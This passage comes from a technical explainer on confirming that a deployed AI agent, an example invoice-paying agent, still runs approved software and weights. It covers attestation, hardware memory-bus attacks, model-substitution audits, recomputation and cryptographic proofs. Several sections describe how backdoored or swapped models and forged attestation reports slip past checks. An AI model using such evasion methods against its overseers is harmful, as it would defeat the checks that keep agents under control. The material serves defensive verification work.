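| The chip's fixed program measures the firmware | *r*₁ = H(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁) | *r*₁, as before |
| The firmware measures the operating system | *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂) | *s*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *n*₂), where *n*₂ is the altered system's hash |
| The operating system measures the agent's software | *r*₃ = H(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃) | H(*s*₂ ‖ *x*), where *x* is any value the altered system sends |

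The firmware is intact, so it records the altered system's true hash before that system runs. The altered system can then misreport the third stage by sending any value *x*. To go undetected, it needs an *x* for which H(*s*₂ ‖ *x*) equals *r*₃. Since *s*₂ differs from *r*₂, this means finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256. Later stages can't restore the register to its expected value either, because they can only add to it.

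Nothing measures the fixed program itself, so the whole chain depends on the chip's maker having built it correctly. Measured boot reveals a change to anyone who can read the register and trust the reading, but it does not stop the altered system from running.

### Protecting the machine after it starts

An intruder who gains administrator rights after start-up can change the agent's memory without affecting any measurement. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator, makes this harder. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating roles, with the cloud provider running the chip, the chip's maker securing it, and the customer controlling the data.

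Cloud providers usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system but shares a physical computer with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read and change everything in them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors remove this access. The hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. It also detects attempts to swap pages of memory, move them or put back old ones. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

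A security processor on the AMD chip measures the virtual machine as it loads, using the same chaining as measured boot. For each page of memory, it hashes the previous result together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions. Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final measurement. In a typical set-up, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and initial files, its start-up options and the processor's initial state. It does not cover files that the system later reads from a disk or downloads.

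### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is a signed report from hardware that tells a distant party which software was loaded. Suppose the invoice company rents a confidential virtual machine but keeps two secrets on a server in its own office: the key that decrypts the model's weights and the password for the payment service. The office server releases them as follows:

1. It sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
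2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, hashes the public key together with the random number, and passes the hash to the security processor.
3. The security processor signs a report that contains this hash, the start-up measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings.
4. The office server checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from that chip to the maker's root key. It also confirms that the maker has not revoked the chip's certificate.
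5. It compares the measurement with a reference value, which the company calculated in advance from the software it approved. It also checks the hash, the firmware versions and whether debugging is off.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the secrets with the virtual machine's public key and sends them.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying last month's report. The public key ties the report to one virtual machine, so an intruder can't pass on a genuine report from a clean machine and receive the secrets on an altered one. The office server should keep its own copy of the maker's root key because, as Asad and colleagues point out, someone who controls the network could otherwise substitute a false one.

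Because the machine receives the secrets only in the last step, an altered machine can still start, but it cannot decrypt the weights or log in to the payment service. AMD also lets a customer sign the expected measurement beforehand, and the security processor then will not start a virtual machine that doesn't match.

The reference value can be difficult to calculate because two builds of the same program often differ in small ways, such as a timestamp inside the file, and any difference changes the measurement. The company therefore needs a build process that produces the same bytes each time. It also needs a new reference value for every update, and an employee with the authority to approve these values could approve a bad one.

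### What the reports cover when the agent runs on a graphics processor

Large models need a graphics processor, so the protected area has to include one. NVIDIA's recent data-centre cards have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the card and the virtual machine. The card produces its own signed report.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the check for an earlier generation of these cards. Software in the virtual machine sends the card a random number, and the card returns its measurements with a signature. A certificate chain links the signing key to NVIDIA. The verifier then compares every measurement with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for the versions of the driver and card firmware in use. A match shows that a genuine card is in an expected state, but it does not show which model is then loaded onto it.

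| Part of the system | What the signed reports show |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware, kernel and start-up options | Covered by the processor's report |
| Graphics card's identity, firmware state and confidential mode | Covered by the card's report |
| Agent's program, weights, adapters, system prompt and settings | Covered only if they are part of the measured start-up files, or if measured software checks them before use |
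| Agent's memory, invoices and e-mails | Not covered, because they change during ordinary work |
| Changes after loading, including bit flips in the card's memory | Not covered |

The company can extend the chain to the weights by putting their hash inside the measured program and having that program refuse to load any file that doesn't match. An intruder who swaps the weights then has to change the program as well, which changes the measurement. If the program loads whatever file an unmeasured setting points to, the reports are the same whichever model is running.

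Another option is to put the supplier's public signing key in the program and accept any model file with a valid signature. The company can then update the model without a new reference value, but the program would also accept an old version or one signed with a stolen key. The exact hash seems safer for an agent that makes payments, whose model probably changes only a few times a year.

Administrators can also undermine a correct attestation report with ordinary tools. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine after it has passed attestation. Their design adds a small operating-system component, covered by the start-up measurement, that hashes the AI application as it runs. A separate service releases keys only to an application with an approved hash. The design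 also turns off the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

### How much speed the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the performance of the same machine with and without confidential computing. The machine had eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors and an Intel processor running TDX.

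| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Language model on one processor, with software patches | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four processors | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight processors | About 3% |
| Running models with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight processors | 10–13% |

The calculations take about as long as before. The delay comes from communication, because the main processor has to encrypt each instruction that starts work on the card, which raised the time per instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that sent about 181 instructions separately for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the software combined the instructions into a single prepared batch, protection made the step take only 1.04 times as long. Encrypting the traffic between several cards adds further delay,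 which explains why training slows down more.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software, and they did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. Schambach and colleagues found a much larger loss on an older NVIDIA H200. Protection cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 35% to 63%, with the smallest loss when the card handled many requests at once. Their result fits the range for unsuitable software better than the range for well-chosen settings, though the hardware and the model also differed. An agent that reads a few hundred invoices a day could probably tolerate either loss.

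### Apple's published measurements

The invoice company can calculate its own reference values because it chose the software, but customers of a public AI service normally can't because they never see what the servers run. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a larger model than the user's iPhone or other Apple device can run.

In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release and record its measurement in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the customer's device performs the attestation check and encrypts the data so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. A secretly altered release would therefore either receive no requests or leave a log entry that outsiders could examine. Apple also left out the remote command sessions that administrators normally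 use, which removes the route that Schambach and colleagues describe.

Publishing the software lets researchers check it for bad behaviour, but someone still has to do so and recognise what they find. The customer also has to trust Apple's hardware, and Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and operates the servers. With a separate chip maker, a dishonest operator at least could not certify false hardware alone. Apple's safeguards include photographing each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, activating a tamper switch, and having an outside observer monitor later checks.

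### Attacks on the connection to memory

In autumn 2025, two groups of academic researchers published three attacks that show how much these guarantees depend on the physical security of the machine. Each attack requires physical access to the machine and uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Protection it broke | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
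| WireTap | Intel SGX, which protects single programs, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The ability to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The equipment is cheap. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments, puts the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Their attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, which a dishonest owner already has.

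The underlying weakness is these processors' deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out the secret behind them. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not encrypt memory this way. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change let Intel increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

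The encryption also had no integrity or freshness checks, so someone with access to the memory connection could change the encrypted data or put back an old value without being detected. Battering RAM exploited this gap by redirecting memory accesses, while WireTap and TEE.fail only had to observe the traffic.

With an Intel attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports that appeared to come from a fully updated machine. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the workload without protection. A dishonest host could do the same to the invoice company by extracting an attestation key from one server and running the agent on an ordinary machine. The host would then receive the key to the weights and the payment password.

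AMD and Intel regard such attacks as outside what their products promise to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack does not change that position. Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode on some newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode detects altered data, so it should do little against an attacker who only observes data. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

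The makers' position is consistent with their published terms, but many customers use this hardware because they don't want to trust the machine's operator. Some services have responded by checking whether a processor is in a known data centre, or by releasing secrets only to listed chips. The invoice company could likewise accept only its cloud provider's chips. A key taken from some other server would then be useless, though the company would again be relying on the provider to guard its building.

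### Software attacks published in 2026

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could use software alone to read and change the memory of a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and could also forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers disclosed the flaw in April and measured a 100% success rate.

A second attack undermines the rule that a verifier should reject outdated firmware. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a root secret and the firmware version, so that someone who breaks old firmware cannot sign as if the chip had been updated. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability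 to replace its firmware, but not physical access.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier one. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says the company fixed the earlier problem in 2021 and that later firmware is not affected. The fix helps against an outsider who cannot change an updated machine's firmware, but much less against a dishonest owner, who can install the old firmware, extract the secret and then claim to have updated. A verifier can avoid the problem by refusing all Milan processors, which it can identify from their certificates.

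AMD has fixed other flaws. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from November 2025 to January 2026, and Shen and Qin report that AMD has also issued updates for a group of software attacks, including FABRICKED. These updates protect a customer only if the verifier requires them. AMD's newest report format helps by listing which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. It also shows whether the machine checked at start-up for one kind of memory redirection, although Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades that check.

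### Hardware that erases its own keys

Banks have long kept important keys in hardware designed to resist attackers who can physically reach it. Some of these devices have a mesh of fine wires or other sensors around the circuit. If someone drills through the casing or opens it, the sensors trigger the erasure of the keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device has no outside power, so an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging it.

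FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software, defines four security levels. For physical protection, they require roughly the following:

- **Level 1:** ordinary production-quality parts.
- **Level 2:** seals or coatings that show signs of tampering.
- **Level 3:** a strong enclosure, and circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4:** detection of an attempt to get in from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

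A certificate applies to a particular device and the boundary its maker chose. If an invoice company kept its payment key in a level 4 device, a thief who stole the device would struggle to extract the key. But an altered agent could still send the device a $48,000 payment to sign, and the device would sign it unless it also checked for approval.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar protection for AI chips. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the chip and a second processor that monitors the chip's use, so that companies or governments could verify each other's claims about AI development. The enclosure would also support Omohundro's approach, in which altered machines lose the keys that identify them as approved. An enclosure that included the main processor and its memory could stop someone from fitting an interposer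 unnoticed.

Enclosing an AI server is harder than enclosing a bank's key store. A single B200 chip can give off about a kilowatt of heat, so coolant and fast data cables have to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for an attacker. Technicians also need to get inside to replace faulty parts, and a false alarm could disable very expensive equipment. Petrie and colleagues describe a design, but nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure would withstand an attack by a state with time and several machines to practise on.

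### Which attackers attestation stops

Attestation works best against an intruder who breaks into the host over the internet. If they alter the measured software on the disk, the next report won't match and the office server will withhold the secrets. If they take over the hypervisor, memory encryption should keep them out of the virtual machine, provided the processor has the current fixes and the verifier requires them. The intruder can still switch the agent off, because none of these systems guarantees availability.

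Remote attestation gives much less protection against someone who attacks the agent's software from within. A supplier could exploit a flaw in the program that reads invoices, or plant a false note in the agent's memory, and the report would still list the approved software. Restarting the machine and attesting it again removes an intruder whose access exists only in the running software, but it leaves the false note and the flaw that let the intruder in.

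The owner of the machine is the hardest adversary to exclude. A large cloud provider has a reputation to lose and employs guards, so a single dishonest technician may struggle to attach equipment to the right server. An unknown host that owns its hardware doesn't face these obstacles and can practise on spare machines for months. The invoice company should therefore be reluctant to send a payment password to such a host, even when the attestation report is valid.

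## Checking the running model by its outputs

A company can ask for a signed hardware report only if the machine's owner has set up the machine to produce one. If the invoice company sends its invoices to a model on a provider's servers and gets back only text, it cannot hash the weights or inspect the graphics card, so it can judge the model only by its answers. The simplest test compares those answers statistically with the expected model's. The company learns more if a trusted party repeats the model's calculation, and most if the provider supplies a cryptographic proof of it.

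### Inputs that react to small changes

An altered model may answer ordinary inputs exactly as before. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, an early version of a 2019 conference paper, therefore designed inputs whose answers are especially likely to change. They studied image classifiers that a customer uploads to a cloud service after keeping a copy. If *W* stands for the weights and *f*(*W*, *x*) for the model's output on picture *x*, the sensitivity of the picture is

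$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|^2.$$

The derivative measures how much each output changes when a weight changes slightly, and *S* is the sum of the squares of these effects. The researchers started from an ordinary picture and adjusted it in small steps to increase *S*, stopping before the picture looked unnatural. The customer records the correct label for the finished picture and later sends the picture to the service. If the service returns a different label, the model has changed.

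In one test, He and colleagues put a backdoor into a face-recognition model by retraining selected weights. One sensitive picture revealed the change in 94.1% of trials, two in 99.8% and three in all of them, even though the service returned only its top label. They also altered a model to misread stop signs. Two sensitive pictures revealed this change in almost every trial, while two ordinary pictures revealed it in 10.6%. The customer doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger, because the model's outputs on sensitive pictures are easily altered by changes to its weights.

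The method is less reliable if the provider is dishonest. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that a provider can often recognise such pictures and use a saved copy of the original model to answer them. The pictures may then detect less than ordinary ones would.

### Comparing samples of text

The classifiers that He and colleagues tested always gave the same answer to the same picture, so there were no false alarms. A language model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so even an untouched model can give different answers to the same question. The tester therefore has to compare many answers from each model.

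Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a provider and to a trusted copy of the model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token. The test then calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{TT} + \bar{k}_{PP} - 2\,\bar{k}_{TP},$$

where the three terms are the average similarity between two trusted answers, between two of the provider's answers, and between one answer of each kind.

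For example, suppose both models answer an invoice with one word. The trusted model answers "wait" 80% of the time and "pay" 20% of the time, while the provider's model answers "wait" 60% of the time and "pay" 40%. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two of the provider's match with probability 0.52, and one of each match with probability 0.56. This gives

$$D = 0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08.$$

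If the two models answered with the same probabilities, *D* would be zero on average. In a small sample *D* can be above zero by chance, so the tester first measures how large it gets when both sets of answers come from the trusted model. The tester then sets the alarm threshold so that these trusted-model comparisons exceed it at most 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. The test detected models that they had compressed or watermarked (made to generate text with a hidden statistical pattern) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much less likely to detect a change when the only difference was that the weights were stored in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through the data.

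In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The differences don't prove tampering, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or set up the random choice of tokens incorrectly.

### Tests cheap enough to repeat every hour

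A test can't detect changes made after it is run, so the company needs one that it can afford to repeat. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested for model changes by sending models the letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and comparing the average log probabilities of ten replies from each model. They measured accuracy by how often a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%. Across small changes to five open-weight models, their method reached 91.5% and model equality testing reached 67.0%. Hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with model equality testing. Their method needs log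 probabilities, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. The service is set to always choose the most likely token, so only tiny numerical differences decide between the two. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the service then gives the same answer every time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 90% on the same measure of accuracy, and 87% even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

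The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one. The invoice company would likewise have to investigate each alarm.

### Audits of providers and resellers

A dishonest provider can make a substitution harder to notice by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be coming from that model. The test adjusts for settings that affect every answer, such as the amount of randomness, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

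When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 apparently honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected the substitution. Model equality testing also failed to detect 10% substitution in the researchers' comparison, after they adjusted it to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

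*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs. If a share ε of answers comes from the substitute, and each of those answers gives it away with probability *q*, the auditor misses the substitution with probability at most δ after

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests. For a small model compressed to 4 bits per weight, *q* was 0.42 on a well-chosen question. Catching it in 10% of answers with 95% probability would therefore take about 72 requests. On a different question *q* was only 0.06, too close to the 5% rate of false signals to be useful.

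Complete replacement of a model is easier to detect. *KBF* (2026) used questions at the edge of what a model knows and detected all 155 substitutions it tested, with no false alarms on 16 controls where the model had not been substituted. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Some changes of settings triggered an alarm even when the model was the right one, because the method tests behaviour and not weights.

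Resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 model offerings from three such services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing their checks once does not show that a service will keep using the right model.

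### Why a rare backdoor passes

These tests work only if differences appear within a few hundred answers. Suppose an intruder at the provider keeps the original model running and sends only invoices with one reference number to an altered copy. All other answers come from the original, so the company could ask a million ordinary questions without finding a difference.

A backdoor in the weights may be easier to detect if the intruder added it by ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tends to slightly change answers unrelated to the backdoor, and the tests by Chauvin and colleagues can detect very small changes. An intruder who knows this can train the altered model to match the original on ordinary inputs. Comparing answers provably won't expose the cryptographic backdoors described earlier unless the tester has the secret key.

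### Repeating the calculation

A trusted party with a clean copy of the weights can check an answer by running that copy on the same input. If a backdoor caused the provider's model to approve an invoice for an unauthorized $48,000 payment, the clean copy would probably give a different answer. This works even if nobody knows the trigger, because the invoice contains it.

The checker can't require identical numbers, because the effect of rounding depends on the order of the operations. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

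Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up billions of products. Different graphics processors may add them in different orders, and the order can change even on a single processor, depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling. Most of the resulting differences are harmless. If two tokens are nearly tied, however, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Chauvin and colleagues mention software designed to make results independent of the number of requests, which would remove one cause of these differences.

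*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the model's intermediate values within a tolerance. As the provider's model writes an answer, the provider's software stores a compact encoding of some of these values. The checker runs the prompt and finished answer through a clean copy of the model and tests whether the resulting values are close enough to the encoded ones. An ordinary hash would not work, because the smallest rounding difference would change it completely.

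The code takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and it had no false alarms on different hardware. These tests were limited, however, and an attacker who knows the tolerance could look for an alteration small enough to stay within it.

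*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether a provider is running the agreed model. The provider and the checker agree in advance on the weights, the precision, the settings and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. An honest provider's answers should then differ from the checker's only because of rounding. The checker runs the model on each prompt and answer, measures the discrepancy, and decides whether it is too large for rounding to explain.

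Checking an answer is much faster than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers around the world. Checking the text from those computers with TOPLOC was up to 100 times faster than writing it.

### How many answers to check

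In *INTELLECT-2*, the checkers could save more work by testing only a random sample of the answers. Contributors were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work, and did not know in advance which answers would be checked. This gives contributors an incentive to be honest on every answer, but works less well against a thief who needs to cheat only once.

If a share *p* of answers is altered, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

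$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of outputs are altered, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered output. The chance falls to about 0.03% if one output in a million is altered.

| Share of answers altered | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

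These figures depend on the checker recognising every altered answer it examines, and on the provider having to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker has chosen.

The invoice company can do better than random sampling because it knows which answers could cost it the most. If it receives 5,000 over-limit invoices a year, or about 14 a day, it could recheck every one before sending the money. It should select them by the amount of the requested transfer, not by the model's description of the invoice, which an attacker may have altered. It could still check smaller payments at random, although a thief might then divert one of those instead.

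Recomputation requires a copy of the weights, so the company can only do it alone if the model is open-weight. For a closed model, the company would need an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights and who checks the provider's claims independently.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A cryptographic proof could let the company itself check a closed model's answer, because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and Freivalds' test can check a matrix product with far less computation than multiplying the matrices again.

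Suppose a provider claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a single list is much quicker than multiplying two matrices. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of *C* should be 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. If *r* is (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), and the checker misses it.

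A wrong product passes one round at most half the time. Wherever *C* has a wrong entry, one of the random zeros and ones determines whether that error counts towards the result. Once the others are fixed, at most one of its two possible values can make the errors cancel. With a fresh random list in each round, the chance of missing the error 20 times in a row is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

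which is below one in a million.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. Each round of the test takes about 50 million, so 20 rounds take about 1 billion, or 68 times fewer. If the provider must state *C* before the checker picks the random lists, it cannot prepare an error that will pass.

### Proving that a committed model gave the answer

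Freivalds' test is not enough for a closed model, because the checker has to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, the steps are:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that works like a hash and fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The company sends a prompt and receives an answer with a proof.
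3. The company's software uses the commitment, the prompt and the answer to check the proof.
4. If the check succeeds, the company can be confident that the committed weights produced the answer.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues call this property computational integrity in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of forging a valid proof. A provider can supply a proof with every answer, whereas random sampling leaves some answers unchecked.

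The main obstacle is how long the proof takes to produce. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The proof was only 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose main subject is proving how a model was trained, reports times for one pass over 512 tokens. Four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters took 41 to 59 seconds, and one with 13 billion took 131 seconds. These times include only the operations the proof covers, so a complete proof could take longer. The systems may also have run on different hardware, so exact comparisons with zkLLM are unreliable.

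Softmax, rather than matrix multiplication, is now the slowest part to prove. It is a function within the attention mechanism (which relates each token to the others), and it turns scores into proportions that add up to one. For the four smaller models, softmax took 56% to 64% of the total time, while the main matrix products outside attention took about 4 to 6 seconds. Proof systems handle functions like softmax less easily than multiplication and addition.

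Another way to save time is to prove each layer of the model separately, as *NanoZK* (2026) does, so that many computers can work at once. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for small models. The company also checks that the commitment matches the announced model, since a valid proof about a different model would be useless.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much quicker method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, using a hash tree like the one in a public log. It then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, so the checker sees some of the model's weights. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes. Because the checker examines only part of the calculation, a successful check should be weaker evidence about any one answer than a proof that covers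 all of it.

At 131 seconds each, proofs for 300 invoices a day would take about 11 hours. That might be practical for a company that can wait until evening to pay its suppliers. But an agent may call its model several times for each invoice, with far more than 512 tokens of instructions and documents, and many companies would want a model with more than 13 billion parameters. For most of them, recomputation or a hardware report is likely to take less computation.

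### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even an instant, unforgeable proof would show only that the committed model gave this answer to this input. Like a valid signature, it would not rule out a backdoor already in the weights. The company would also need separate evidence that the committed weights are the ones it tested.

If an intruder changes the system prompt but not the model, the provider can still truthfully prove that the right model produced the output. To detect the change, the company has to include the whole input in the check: the system prompt, the notes from memory, the tool descriptions and the invoice. If the provider keeps part of the input secret, it should at least commit to that part so the company can tell when it changes.

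A proof also cannot establish whether a document the model read is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report, where cryptography can establish which website the data came from but not whether it is raining. Similarly, a proof might show that the model read a particular e-mail about a supplier's new bank account, even if a thief wrote it.

A dishonest provider can also exploit the model's randomness. If the model would answer "pay" to an unapproved invoice once in 1,000 tries, the provider could run it until that answer appeared and then prove that the model produced it. The company can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the provider has committed to the weights and the rest of the input.

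## Certified components that hold when the agent is compromised

Hardware reports and output checks both aim to confirm that a company is still running the agent it tested. The company can also assume that an attacker may control the model, its instructions and its memory, and enforce the $10,000 limit in a small separate component that every payment must pass through. If that component is certified, with a checked proof that it meets its specification, the limit no longer depends on the model's weights.

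### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three requirements for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force:

- The system invokes it for every action it governs, with no way round it.
- The programs it restrains cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A payment gate for the invoice agent could fail any of these requirements. If the agent also has a password for the bank's website, it can pay suppliers without using the gate. If the agent has administrator rights on the machine that runs the gate, it can rewrite the gate. If the gate uses a second language model to judge whether a payment looks reasonable, nobody can verify the gate.

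The third requirement is a reason to keep the gate simple. The gate only has to compare amounts, look up approvals and send or refuse a payment, so it doesn't need to read invoices or e-mails.

### Code that arrives with a proof

The company will sometimes need to update its gate, and someone could alter the update on the way. George Necula's proof-carrying code, which he introduced in 1997, lets the receiver check that a program is safe without trusting whoever wrote or delivered it:

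1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
2. The supplier writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's software works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checking program tests whether the proof establishes that statement.
5. If it does, the receiver runs the program.

Experts can take a long time to find a proof, but checking one is mechanical. Suppose the policy is that the gate never sends more than $10,000 without approval. The result of tampering depends on what the attacker changes.

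| Change to the update | Result of the check | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the limit to $100,000 | Rejected, because no valid proof exists for this program | The old gate stays in use |
| Damages the proof | Rejected | The old gate stays in use |
| Lowers the limit to $5,000, with a proof that still fits | Accepted | More payments wait for approval, but the policy holds |
| Makes the gate refuse every payment, with a proof that still fits | Accepted | Suppliers go unpaid, but the policy holds |

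A digital signature would reveal all four changes unless the attacker had stolen the signing key, in which case it would reveal none. Even with the key, the attacker could not produce a valid proof for the $100,000 limit. The company would do best to require both a signature and a proof, since the proof protects only what the policy mentions, while the signature covers the whole file.

The receiver still has to trust its own policy, its checking program and the software that derives the statement. The method also works only for programs that someone can prove correct, so it can't be used on the large language model inside the agent.

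### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to build vehicle software that could resist attack. In a well-known test, the programme used verified components on aircraft. One HACMS project cost US$18 million and ran for four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

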